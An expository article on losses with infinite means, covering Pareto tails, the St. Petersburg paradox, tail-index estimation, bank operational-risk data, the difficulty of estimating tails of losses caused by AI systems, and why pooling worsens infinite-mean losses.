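# Decisions about outcomes with infinite means: what insurance mathematics offers AI agents and their designers

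## What it means for an outcome to have no finite mean

The expected value, or mean, of an uncertain outcome is the sum of its possible sizes, each weighted by its probability. Much of formal decision theory relies on it. Insurers start from the expected claim when they set a premium, and the standard rule for choice under risk is that an agent should take the option with the highest expected value, or the lowest expected loss. (An agent here is any decision-maker, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, and outcomes are losses unless described as gains.) For some outcomes, though, the weighted sum has no finite value, even though every possible loss is finite. Very large losses are rare, but not rare enough to make up for their size, so the total keeps growing without limit as larger and less likely losses are included.

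Suppose a firm must choose between two sites for a plant and expects one serious accident over the plant's life, costing at least 1 million. At the northern site, the chance that the accident costs more than x million is 1/x, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding 100 million and a 0.01% chance of exceeding 10 billion. At the southern site, the chance is 1/√x, so those probabilities are 10% and 1%. The northern site is clearly better, but both expected losses are infinite, so comparing them gives a tie. The tie would remain if the southern site also carried a guaranteed extra cost of 1 billion, or if safeguards there cut the chance of an accident to one in a million. Adding a finite amount to an infinite expected loss, or dividing it by a million, leaves it infinite.

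Risk managers encountered infinite means through their data. In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) identified infinite-mean models as a difficulty for banks that model operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) list published infinite-mean models fitted to data on nuclear accidents, wildfire suppression costs and cyber losses, among others.

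### The Pareto distribution and the tail index

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced in 1895. Its simplest form, Pareto(α), has a smallest value of 1 and one parameter:

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for every x of at least 1.

The parameter α, called the tail index, sets how quickly large outcomes become rarer. Doubling the level cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter of its previous value when α = 2, to a half when α = 1, and only to about 71% when α = 0.5. In units of a million, the northern accident is Pareto(1) and the southern one is Pareto(0.5).

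For a loss that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under the curve P(X > x). A Pareto loss always exceeds any level below 1, so the stretch from 0 to 1 contributes exactly 1, and the rest is an integral:

E[X] = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x^(−α) dx.

The mean is finite only if the integral up to a level u approaches a finite limit as u rises. If α is greater than 1, the integral up to u is (1 − u^(1−α))/(α − 1). The term containing u approaches 0, so the mean is 1 + 1/(α − 1) = α/(α − 1), the formula that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives. If α equals 1, the integral is ln u, which grows without limit. If α is below 1, it is (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), which grows faster still. The mean is therefore finite only when α is greater than 1.

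Splitting the integral into doublings (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on) shows why α determines whether the mean is finite. When α = 2, each interval adds half as much as the one before, so the total is finite. When α = 1, every interval adds the same amount, ln 2 or about 0.69, so the total over infinitely many intervals is infinite. When α = 0.5, each interval adds more than the one before, and the interval from one billion to two billion adds over 30,000 times as much as the interval from 1 to 2. Almost all of such a mean therefore comes from outcomes larger than any that people have seen.

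The mean rises quickly as α falls toward 1. It is 2 at α = 2, 11 at α = 1.1 and 101 at α = 1.01. But the last two distributions are hard to tell apart in a sample of ordinary size, and analysts often have fewer than a hundred large losses from which to estimate α.

A simple calculation can produce an infinite mean. Chen and Wang point out that if U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. Its distribution is Pareto(1), since 1/U exceeds x exactly when U falls below 1/x. A ratio whose denominator can be close to zero is therefore a natural place to look for an infinite mean.

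### Infinite variance, infinite mean, undefined mean

People often run three conditions together under the heading of heavy tails, and they call for different treatment.

A distribution can have a finite mean and an infinite variance. A Pareto loss has finite variance only when α exceeds 2, so Pareto(1.5) has a mean of 3 but no finite variance. Averages of such losses converge to the mean, but slowly. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives the total of N draws as N times the mean plus a fluctuation of order N^(1/α), which implies that the error in the average shrinks like N^(1/α − 1). With finite variance, an agent needs four times the data to halve the error. At α = 1.5 it needs eight times the data, and at α = 1.1 about two thousand times. Even at α = 2, where convergence is much better, Nassim Taleb finds in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that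 sums of a thousand draws are little closer to a normal distribution than sums of a hundred. Expected value still ranks options here, but it is harder for the agent to learn from experience.

Pareto(1) has an infinite mean, and so does the best-known example in the literature, which is a gain. In the St. Petersburg lottery, which grew out of a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads and then pays the player 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. The prize is 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8, and the expected gain is

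(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Three times in four the player wins 4 dollars or less, and Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. As Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, observe, the lottery is a discrete version of Pareto(1): in both, the chance of exceeding 2^k is 2^(−k).

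Two of these lotteries can tie in the same way as the firm's two sites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which pays one dollar more than the St. Petersburg lottery however the coin falls. The Petrograd game is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected value. The entry also reports that Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson call the paradox contagious, because any option with a positive chance of playing the lottery, however small, also has infinite expected value. Most remedies, from Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility onwards, reduce the value assigned to large prizes or disregard small chances.

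An undefined mean is a different problem from an infinite one. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve centred on zero with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). Its tails on both sides thin out about as slowly as those of Pareto(1), so its positive half contributes plus infinity to the mean and its negative half contributes minus infinity. The result of combining them depends on the limits one chooses. Adding up the outcomes from −R to R, weighted by their probability, gives zero for every R because the curve is symmetric, but going from −R to 2R gives a total that approaches (ln 2)/π, about 0.22, as R grows. The distribution gives no reason to prefer either set of limits. The same problem arises in the Pasadena game, a coin-flipping game by Harris Nover and Hájek in which wins and losses alternate. Its expected value is ln 2 if one adds the terms in the order of the flips, and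 half of that in another order.

Chen and Wang count the Cauchy distribution among infinite-mean models because the absolute size of a Cauchy outcome has an infinite mean. The mean of the outcome itself is undefined, and the difference matters for decisions. An infinite expected loss implies that an agent should pay any finite price to avoid it, even if that advice is bad, whereas an undefined mean gives no guidance. Pure losses can't have an undefined mean, because there are no gains to offset them. An undefined mean requires heavy tails in both directions, as in a venture with a Pareto(1) gain and an independent Pareto(1) loss.

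### What a run of infinite-mean losses looks like

Every sample of losses has a finite average, so an infinite mean appears in the records only as an average that does not settle as the sample grows. Each of n independent Pareto(1) losses has a 1/n chance of exceeding n, so the sample will contain about one loss above n and seldom any very far above it. The sample therefore behaves roughly as if the distribution stopped near n. Losses between 1 and n contribute the integral of x·x^(−2) over that range to the mean, which is ln n. *On exact laws of large numbers for Oppenheim expansions with infinite mean* (2020) also relies on a truncated mean that grows logarithmically, and finds totals that grow like n ln n.

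*Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) reports that the total of n Pareto(1) draws centres on n ln n with a spread of about (π/2)n. The average is therefore about ln n plus noise of size 1.6, which does not shrink as the sample grows. The value of ln n is 4.6 for a hundred losses, 9.2 for ten thousand and 13.8 for a million, and most samples average somewhat more than this because the noise is skewed upwards. Below α = 1 the average grows much faster, because the total scales like n^(1/α). For Pareto(0.5) the total grows with the square of n, so the average of ten thousand losses is typically a hundred times the average of one hundred.

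When losses have no finite mean, the largest one can make up much of the total. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, collects the main results on how the total compares with its largest term. When α is below 1, the expected ratio of total to largest approaches 1/(1 − α) as the sample grows. At α = 0.5 that limit is 2, so even in a very large sample the total is on average only about twice the largest loss. The largest loss's share of the total shrinks to zero with probability one only if the mean is finite.

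Pareto(1) is a borderline case. In a typical large sample, the biggest loss makes up a small and slowly falling share of the total, roughly 1/ln n. But the chance that the next loss exceeds n ln n, roughly the total so far, is 1/(n ln n), and the sum of these chances over all n is infinite. So in an endless run, losses comparable to the total of all earlier losses keep occurring. The same arithmetic explains two seemingly conflicting theorems about the St. Petersburg lottery, both of which *The Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund-Type Strong Law of Large Numbers with General Normalizing Sequences* (2021) cites. William Feller proved that the total of n plays, divided by n log₂ n, is very likely to be close to 1 once n is large. Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins showed that this ratio nevertheless does not converge to 1 along a single unending sequence of plays.

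An unusually bad total is normally due to one loss. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, makes this precise for every tail index α below 2, which includes some losses with finite means. If the total exceeds a sufficiently high level, then almost certainly exactly one loss exceeded that level by itself and the rest together were small in comparison. According to *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021), the other losses can still be pictured at α = 1 as fluctuating around a predictable level, with a single jump added. For α below 1, they have no such level to fluctuate around.

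### Why more data and more simulation do not help

The law of large numbers justifies learning a mean from experience. If the mean is finite, the average of independent draws converges to it with probability one. Chen and Wang note that when the mean is infinite, the average goes to infinity with probability one, and methods that rely on the law stop working. Their example is Monte Carlo simulation, in which an analyst or program draws many outcomes from a model and reports their average as an estimate of the mean.

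A simulation of Pareto(1) losses will not crash or return an error. Ten thousand draws might average 10 or 11, a plausible figure that mostly reflects the number of draws. The usual check is to double the number of draws and see whether the average changes. But doubling n raises ln n by only 0.69, well within the noise of 1.6, so the estimate appears to have converged even though it has not. The usual error bar is also unreliable, because the program computes it from the sample variance, which grows with the sample, so the bar stays about as wide however long the run.

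One objection is that no real loss has an infinite mean, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept that the money is finite, but answer that infinite-mean models often fit the observed losses better than the alternatives. They also cite Benoit Mandelbrot's point that finite sample averages cannot rule out such a model, since those averages may keep rising as data come in. Their argument seems right, though limited. If an agent's losses follow a Pareto(1) curve up to some enormous bound, their mean is finite, but over any amount of experience the agent is likely to gather, its average loss will climb as it would without the bound.

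Simulation can still estimate other quantities, such as probabilities. For Pareto(1), the share of simulated losses above 100 converges to 1%, because each draw counts as either 0 or 1 and no single draw can outweigh the rest. Comparisons based on such probabilities still work when the mean is infinite.

### Comparing losses by their probabilities and quantiles

The strongest comparison of this kind is first-order stochastic dominance. X stochastically dominates Y if X is at least as likely as Y to exceed every level. A Pareto(0.5) loss dominates a Pareto(1) loss because it has a 10% chance of exceeding 100, compared with 1% for the Pareto(1) loss, and the ordering is the same at every other level above 1. The dominance is also clear when a single random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, determines both losses. The northern accident then costs 1/U and the southern one costs 1/U², which is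 never smaller. Any agent that prefers smaller losses and cares only about their probabilities has reason to build in the north, whatever its attitude to risk.

Dominance often gives no ranking. Suppose the firm could build a much smaller plant in the south, where every accident would cost a tenth as much. The chance of a loss above 5 million would be 14% in the south and 20% in the north, but the chance of a loss above a billion would be 1% in the south and 0.1% in the north. The curves cross at 10 million, so neither site dominates, and both means are infinite.

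Value-at-Risk (VaR) summarizes a distribution by one quantile. At level p, it is the smallest amount x such that the loss is at most x with probability at least p. For a Pareto loss this is (1 − p)^(−1/α), so the 99% VaR of Pareto(1) is 100, which the loss exceeds in one case out of a hundred. VaR is finite for every distribution, so it can be used even when the mean is infinite. But a comparison of two risks can depend on the level chosen. At 80%, the small southern plant looks safer than the northern one, with a VaR of 2.5 million against 5 million, but at 99% its VaR is 1 billion against 100 million. VaR also doesn't show how large the losses beyond the quantile can be. A loss that followed the Pareto(1) curve up to 100 and could never go higher would have the same 99% VaR as Pareto(1).

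Expected Shortfall (ES) fills that gap by averaging the VaR over all levels above p, which for a Pareto loss is the average loss beyond the quantile. For Pareto(2), the 99% VaR is 10 and the 99% ES is 20. For Pareto(1), the ES is infinite because the integral of 1/v from 0 to 0.01 diverges. Bank and insurance regulators use both VaR and ES.

| Loss | Mean | Chance of exceeding 100 | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
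|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto(2) | 2 | 0.01% | 10 | 20 |
| Pareto(1.1) | 11 | 0.6% | 66 | 724 |
| Pareto(1) | infinite | 1% | 100 | infinite |
| Pareto(0.5) | infinite | 10% | 10,000 | infinite |

As α falls from 1.1 to 1, the probabilities and the VaR change moderately, while the mean and the ES become infinite. The ES is more informative than the VaR only as long as the mean is finite.

### Gains and losses

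These definitions apply equally to gains, but the conclusions often reverse. If the two sites offered profits of 1/U and 1/U² instead of accident costs, the southern one would be the obvious choice. A risk-averse agent gives each extra dollar of gain less weight, which can make the value of an infinite-mean gain finite, as Bernoulli's logarithm does for the St. Petersburg lottery. The same agent gives each extra dollar of loss more weight, so an infinite-mean loss stays infinite. Chen and colleagues show that, for Pareto outcomes with infinite mean, whether to spread a stake over several independent prospects depends on whether the outcomes are gains or losses, not on how risk-averse the agent is. Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean Pareto distributions in decision making*, gives entrepreneurship as an example on the gain side, where the advice for catastrophic losses is reversed.

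## How analysts judge that a mean is infinite

Since the average of any sample is finite, no data set can show directly that a mean is infinite. Analysts instead use recorded losses to estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, a rate expressed as the tail index α. They then assume that the same rate holds for losses larger than any on record, and conclude that the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. That conclusion depends on the assumption, which, unlike the estimate, can't be tested against the data because it concerns losses that nobody has seen.

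The simplest evidence is a graph. If an analyst plots the share of losses above each level on logarithmic axes, Pareto losses fall on a straight line with slope −α, because ln P(X > x) = −α ln x. A slope shallower than −1 suggests an infinite mean. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, drew such plots for the operational losses of six large banks. Many were roughly straight and lay near or above a reference line of slope −1, which would make the expected loss infinite for many types of loss. The researchers took this as a warning against relying on simple graphs, and argued that the tails are lighter than they first look.

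### The Hill estimator

Analysts can use the Hill estimator to calculate α instead of judging it by eye. If a Pareto loss X exceeds some threshold t, the chance that ln(X/t) is greater than y is e^(−αy). These logarithms therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so their average estimates 1/α, and the reciprocal of that average estimates α.

Suppose the five largest losses in a data set are 100, 40, 20, 12 and 10, and the smallest of these serves as the threshold. Dividing each loss by 10 gives 10, 4, 2, 1.2 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 2.303, 1.386, 0.693, 0.182 and 0, which add up to 4.564. Dividing this sum by five gives 0.913, and α is the reciprocal, about 1.10. A Pareto model starting at 10 would then have a mean of about 115. Dividing the sum by four instead gives 1.141, so α is about 0.88, and the mean is infinite because α is below 1.

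The formula in Chen and Wang's review divides by the number of losses, k, but the review notes that some versions divide by k − 1, which is four here. The argument for dividing by four is that the smallest loss sets the threshold, so its logarithm is always zero and carries no information. For exact Pareto data, dividing by four gives an unbiased estimate of 1/α, but the reciprocal of that estimate overstates α on average. An unbiased estimate of α requires dividing by three, which gives 0.66.

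With a hundred large losses, the convention changes the estimate by only 1%, and sampling error matters far more. For exact Pareto data, the five losses above give a 95% confidence interval for α from 0.24 to 1.92, which includes both extreme infinite-mean models and models with nearly finite variance. In larger samples, the standard error is about α/√k, so an analyst who estimates α at 0.85 needs about 120 losses in the tail to rule out α = 1. Chen and Wang suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating the top 1% to 5% of the data as the tail, so the analyst needs about 2,500 to 12,000 losses in total.

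The analyst must also choose the threshold. A low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, and a high one leaves few losses to work with. In the small example, still using k − 1, thresholds of 40, 20, 12 and 10 give estimates of 1.09, 0.87, 0.78 and 0.88. Analysts usually draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k, and look for a stretch where it is stable. In Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles near 0.85 at a threshold around the top 5% of the sample. Kousky and Cooke's plot in *The Unholy Trinity* (2009), for property damage from US natural disasters between 1960 and 2007, does not settle, and they could not tell from it whether the mean was infinite or only the variance. There are many other estimators, and *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) cites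 a review of more than one hundred.

### Fitting a curve above a threshold

Few data sets follow a pure Pareto curve, even among the larger losses. The other standard method therefore fits a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold u. When the tail is heavy, it has the form

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), for y of at least 0.

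Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. Since ξ equals 1/α, the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A pure Pareto(α) loss fits this formula exactly at every threshold above 1, with ξ = 1/α and β = u/α. (Some authors call ξ the tail index, as *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) does, so a "tail index above 1" can mean opposite things in different papers.)

A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies this approach. As the threshold rises, the excesses of a very wide class of distributions approach a generalized Pareto form, and no other non-degenerate limit is possible. Analysts usually estimate ξ and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Chen and Wang also mention the method of probability-weighted moments, but its standard version uses the sample mean and cannot give a ξ above 1, so it cannot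 detect an infinite mean.

To check the fit, analysts often use a mean-excess plot, which shows the average amount by which losses above each level exceed it. For a Pareto loss with α greater than 1, the average excess over a level u is u/(α − 1), so the plot is a straight line. When α is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite at every level, but the average computed from a sample is always finite and can look normal. For the five losses above, the average excess is 33 over a level of 10, 41 over 12, 50 over 20 and 60 over 40. Those points rise with a slope of about 0.9, which would suggest an α of about 2.1, more than twice the Hill estimate of 0.88. Changing the largest loss from 100 to 1,000 would raise the average excess over 40 from 60 to 960.

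Kousky and Cooke demonstrate the problem using idealized Pareto samples, whose mean-excess plots are not straight even when α is 2 or 3. They instead add losses together in random groups of 10 or 50 and check whether the rising plot flattens. It did for US crop insurance payments but hardly at all for flood insurance claims. A plot that hardly flattens is useful evidence of infinite variance, but it doesn't show whether α is below 1. A mean-excess plot can still show that a tail is heavy, as it did in *How to Model Operational Risk, If You Must* (Embrechts, 2006) for about ten years of losses at a large financial institution.

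### Published estimates

Chen and Wang collect estimates from many fields, a selection of which follows. They quote most of them without confidence intervals.

| Loss | Estimated α | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | Eight business lines, 89 banks |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Derived with standard seismic theory |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | A 2012 study, with similar results in 2013 |
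| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Studies from 2019 and 2020 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 | A 2024 study |
| Wildfire suppression costs | 0.85 | Hill estimate, Alberta |
| Marine insurance losses | 0.9 | One French insurer |
| Fire insurance losses | about 1 | A reinsurance broker's Belgian data |
| IT project cost overruns | can be 1 or less | Tail of the overruns, a 2022 study |

The range for earthquakes includes values above and below 1, so the mean could be finite or infinite. The range for cyber risk looks more decisive, but both studies it comes from are at least six years old, and attackers' methods have changed since. The entry for IT projects shows only that some overruns have tails this heavy.

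The bank figures are based on the most data. *The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) uses more than 47,000 losses collected in 2002 by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Moscadelli pooled the banks' losses by line of business and found that the generalized Pareto model described the largest losses well. The estimated α was below 1 in six of the eight lines.

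Sources disagree on how many of the six are statistically significant. Chen and Wang count two at the 95% level. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, count three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. Either count is higher than chance would explain, because if α were exactly 1 in every line, fewer than one line in eight should pass such a test by chance. But the lowest estimate, about 0.72 for commercial banking, isn't among the significant ones. The estimate for asset management, 1.18, implies a finite mean, but the fit used only 107 losses above the threshold. The usual standard error for such a fit gives an interval for α of roughly 0.8 to 2, so the mean could still be infinite.

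### What an infinite-mean fit does to bank capital

These estimates mattered because regulators had proposed that large banks use their own models to set the capital they hold against operational losses. The capital had to equal the 99.9% VaR of a year's total losses. Neslehová and colleagues warned that when losses have an infinite mean, one loss can ruin a bank. Cirillo and Taleb take up that argument and add that VaR at such high levels tends to become extremely large, and that if one business line's losses have an infinite mean, so do the whole bank's.

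The arithmetic is simple because, with tails this heavy, an extreme annual total is nearly always due to one loss. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues consider a $100 billion bank with 500 losses a year, each above $10,000. The 99.9% VaR of the bank's annual total is roughly the amount that a single loss exceeds with probability 0.001/500, or one in 500,000. When α is 1, this approximation and their simulation both put the required capital at $5 billion. The approximation gives about $0.6 billion when α is 1.2 and about $130 billion, more than the size of the bank, when α is 0.8. Moscadelli's estimates span that whole range.

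Embrechts concluded from this sensitivity that regulators should set capital at lower quantiles, which analysts can estimate more reliably, because estimates at the 99% or 99.9% level need more data than banks have. Under such a rule, nobody has to decide whether the mean is infinite, but regulators learn less about the losses most likely to destroy a bank.

### Rival explanations of the same data

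De Fontnouvelle and colleagues analysed six banks from the same 2002 collection separately. Heavy-tailed distributions fitted consistently well, but some of the estimates implied implausible amounts of capital. They attributed this partly to small samples. Real losses follow a Pareto curve only far out in the tail, if at all, and an analyst with data on few losses has to set the threshold too low, which biases ξ upwards and makes the tail look heavier than it is. After they corrected for this bias, their estimates implied operational-risk capital of 5% to 9% of the typical bank's minimum requirement. They called the results preliminary because they had one year of data from each bank.

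An implausible capital figure is weak evidence against a fit, because banks may have held too little capital. The frequency of very large losses is a better test. If all 47,000 losses had followed a Pareto curve with α = 0.8 from €10,000 upwards, about one loss a year among those 89 banks would have exceeded €6 billion. That is about the size of Société Générale's loss from fraudulent trading, which Cirillo and Taleb cite as an extreme case. With α = 1, such a loss would occur about once in 13 years. So an α of 0.8 is hard to believe for all the losses together, but an α near 1 is not.

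De Fontnouvelle and colleagues also could not formally reject the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve. A lognormal loss always has a finite mean and variance. On logarithmic axes its tail bends steadily downwards, but the bend can be too slight to notice. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.5, the slope matches an α of 0.95 at the level that 2.3% of losses exceed. The matching α reaches 1.3 only at the level that 0.13% exceed, and a sample of a thousand losses would contain one or two that large. An analyst with such a sample could easily report an infinite mean when the true mean is finite, at about 23 times the median.

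Kabir Dutta and Jason Perry proposed a different rival, the g-and-h distribution, after studying losses from a 2004 data collection. It transforms a standard normal variable Z into

X = a + b · ((e^(gZ) − 1)/g) · e^(hZ²/2),

where g controls the skewness and h the heaviness of the tail. The tail index is 1/h. For whole banks, Dutta and Perry estimated h at between 0.10 and 0.35, so α was between about 3 and 10, and both the mean and the variance were finite. Moscadelli's range for the same general kind of loss was 0.7 to 1.2.

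Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, examined why the two approaches disagree so widely. They simulated a million losses from a g-and-h distribution with g = 4 and h = 0.2, for which the true α is 5. The Hill plot was fairly flat, which is normally taken as a sign of a reliable estimate, but the estimate of α was about 0.8. Even with a million observations, it wrongly implied an infinite mean, because g-and-h losses approach the Pareto form extremely slowly.

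The skewness in that example is higher than Dutta and Perry found in real banks, where g was between about 1.8 and 2.3. With g = 2, the Hill plot gave an α of about 1.4, which is badly wrong but still implies a finite mean. The simulations therefore show that a stable Hill plot doesn't prove that a mean is infinite, but they don't show that Moscadelli's estimates were wrong. Degen and colleagues also applied both methods to 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses. The generalized Pareto and g-and-h fits gave almost equal estimates of the 99% quantile, 27.5 and 27.3, but their estimates of the 99.9% quantile were 121 and 102. Two fits can therefore agree where there are plenty of losses to fit and still differ on rarer, larger ones, and the mean depends on even larger losses.

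Mixed populations can also produce low estimates. If each bank's losses have a thin tail but average size varies greatly from bank to bank, the pooled losses can follow a Pareto curve. Similarly, Kousky and Cooke found that deaths per county and year from US natural disasters between 1995 and 2007 had a very heavy tail, which disappeared once they divided by population. The worst figures came from disasters that struck populous counties. A relief agency that must plan for total deaths does face a heavy tail, but that tail would mislead someone studying how violent disasters are.

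Pooling data over time causes the same problem. Embrechts noted that records of operational losses are uneven because firms became more aware of such losses and changed how they collected the data. Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann concluded in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk* that these data barely satisfy the assumptions of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that includes the Hill and generalized Pareto methods.

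Reporting can also distort the tail, because large losses attract journalists, regulators and lawsuits and are therefore more likely than small ones to enter public databases. If the chance that a loss of size x enters a database is proportional to x^0.3 over the range studied, losses with a true α of 1.1 will appear to have an α of 0.8. More data from the same database will narrow the confidence interval around 0.8 without correcting the error.

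Even a correct estimate of α describes only the range of losses observed. Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8. They had cut the distribution off at 100 million, which made its mean finite, at about 5,940. Two standard fits that did not account for the cut-off both gave an α of about 0.8, which implies an infinite mean.

### Losses caused by AI systems

There appears to be no published estimate of the tail index for losses caused by AI systems. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes that empirical data are scarce and argues from theory that sudden jumps in a system's behaviour go together with heavy-tailed outcomes. This argument gives a reason to expect heavy tails but doesn't provide a value for α.

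The nearest thing to evidence about the tail of AI agents' losses is a trend in the worst cases. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blames Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They conclude that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the most severe risks. But the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, however heavy the tail is. The paper's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. When the number of losses doubles, the largest typically grows by about 40% even for Pareto(2), which has a finite mean.

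Collecting more incidents will not quickly solve the problem, because the systems keep changing. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. A useful estimate requires a hundred or so severe losses, and by the time analysts had collected them, the data would mix systems with very different abilities, safeguards and uses. Analysts could avoid the wait by using the cyber figure of 0.6 to 0.7, but they would have to assume that AI failures spread and cause damage as cyberattacks did before 2020.

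*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes expert judgement instead. Its example is an AI-driven robot that takes over picking goods in a warehouse. The model uses data from older robots for ordinary outcomes and, with a small probability ε, draws an extreme failure from a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ, then revise them as incidents occur. This is a reasonable way to estimate the chance of a moderately large failure, but not the mean. However small ε is, the mean is finite if the experts set ξ at 0.9 and infinite if they set it at 1.1, and nobody's intuition about a new technology can distinguish those two values.

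*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is more cautious. It allows VaR or Expected Shortfall only when the loss distribution is defensible, and otherwise requires stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. This approach is currently better for AI losses, because any value of α would be a guess.

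## Why pooling worsens infinite-mean losses and improves infinite-mean gains

Insurance works by pooling. If many firms agree to share their losses equally, each one swaps its own uncertain loss for a share of the total. When the losses are independent and have a finite mean, that share becomes more predictable as the pool grows. Infinite-mean Pareto losses behave in the opposite way. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that a firm that joins such a pool becomes more likely to lose more than any given amount. (The agents in this section are firms, insurers and investors, and outcomes are losses until the discussion turns to gains.)

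Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent Pareto(α) losses with α of at most 1, and let θ₁, …, θₙ be shares that add up to 1, at least two of them positive. Then, for every x above 1,

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x).

The weighted average therefore stochastically dominates a single loss. Chen and colleagues call this a diversification penalty.

The chance that the average of two losses exceeds x is 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²) for Pareto(1) and √(2x − 1)/x for Pareto(0.5). The table compares these chances with those for one loss, and also includes Pareto(2), which has a finite mean.

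| Level | Pareto(2): one loss | Pareto(2): average of two | Pareto(1): one loss | Pareto(1): average of two | Pareto(0.5): one loss | Pareto(0.5): average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 50% | 64% | 71% | 87% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.62% | 10% | 11.5% | 32% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 1.03% | 10% | 14% |

With Pareto(2) losses, sharing makes a moderate loss slightly more likely and roughly halves the chance of a very large one, which is what people normally want from insurance. With Pareto(1) and Pareto(0.5) losses, sharing makes it more likely that the loss exceeds any given level. At a level of 100, the increase is hardly noticeable for Pareto(1), but for Pareto(0.5) sharing makes exceeding that level 41% more likely.

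### The proof for two losses

Suppose two firms have independent Pareto(1) losses and each pays half the total. A firm on its own loses at least x with probability 1/x, so we must show that the average of the two losses is at least x with probability greater than 1/x.

Each loss is at least 1. If either of them reaches 2x − 1, the total is therefore at least 2x and the average is at least x, whatever the other loss is. The chance that at least one loss reaches 2x − 1 is

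2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

This is larger than 1/x, because x(4x − 3) exceeds (2x − 1)² by x − 1, which is positive when x is above 1. This completes the proof for equal shares.

When x is 10, the argument is based only on the cases in which at least one loss reaches 19. Their probability is 37/361, or 0.1025, which is more than 0.100. The true probability is 0.115, and the remaining 0.012 comes from pairs such as 12 and 9, where neither loss reaches 19 but the total passes 20.

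Chen and colleagues use the same split for unequal shares and add more losses one at a time by induction. For α below 1, they write a Pareto(α) loss as Y^(1/α), where Y is Pareto(1). The curve y^(1/α) bends upwards, so the average of several transformed losses is at least as large as the transform of their average. Since the average of the Y's dominates a single Y, the average of the transformed losses dominates a single transformed loss. The argument works for any increasing function that bends upwards, so the theorem also covers the generalized Pareto distribution when its shape ξ is 1 or more.

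### Why smaller shares do not make up for more frequent losses

A firm in a pool pays less when its own loss is large, but it also pays towards everyone else's. With n equal shares, one loss has to exceed nx to push every share above x by itself. The pool contains n losses that could do this, each with probability (nx)^(−α). At high levels a single loss accounts for nearly all extreme totals, so the chance that a share exceeds x is about

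n · (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) · x^(−α).

That is n^(1−α) times the chance for a firm on its own. For α = 2 and a pool of 100, the factor is 1/100, so pooling makes a large loss much less likely. For α = 0.5, the factor is 10. On its own, a firm with a Pareto(0.5) loss has a 0.1% chance of losing more than a million, and in the pool it has about a 1% chance. At α = 1, the pooled firm's losses are more frequent but smaller, and the two effects cancel, which is why the Pareto(1) penalty is so small at high levels.

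Pooling raises the chance of exceeding a moderate loss much more if the pool is big. The average of 10,000 Pareto(1) losses is typically about 11. Each member's share has a more than 99% chance of exceeding 7, whereas a firm on its own has a 14% chance of losing that much.

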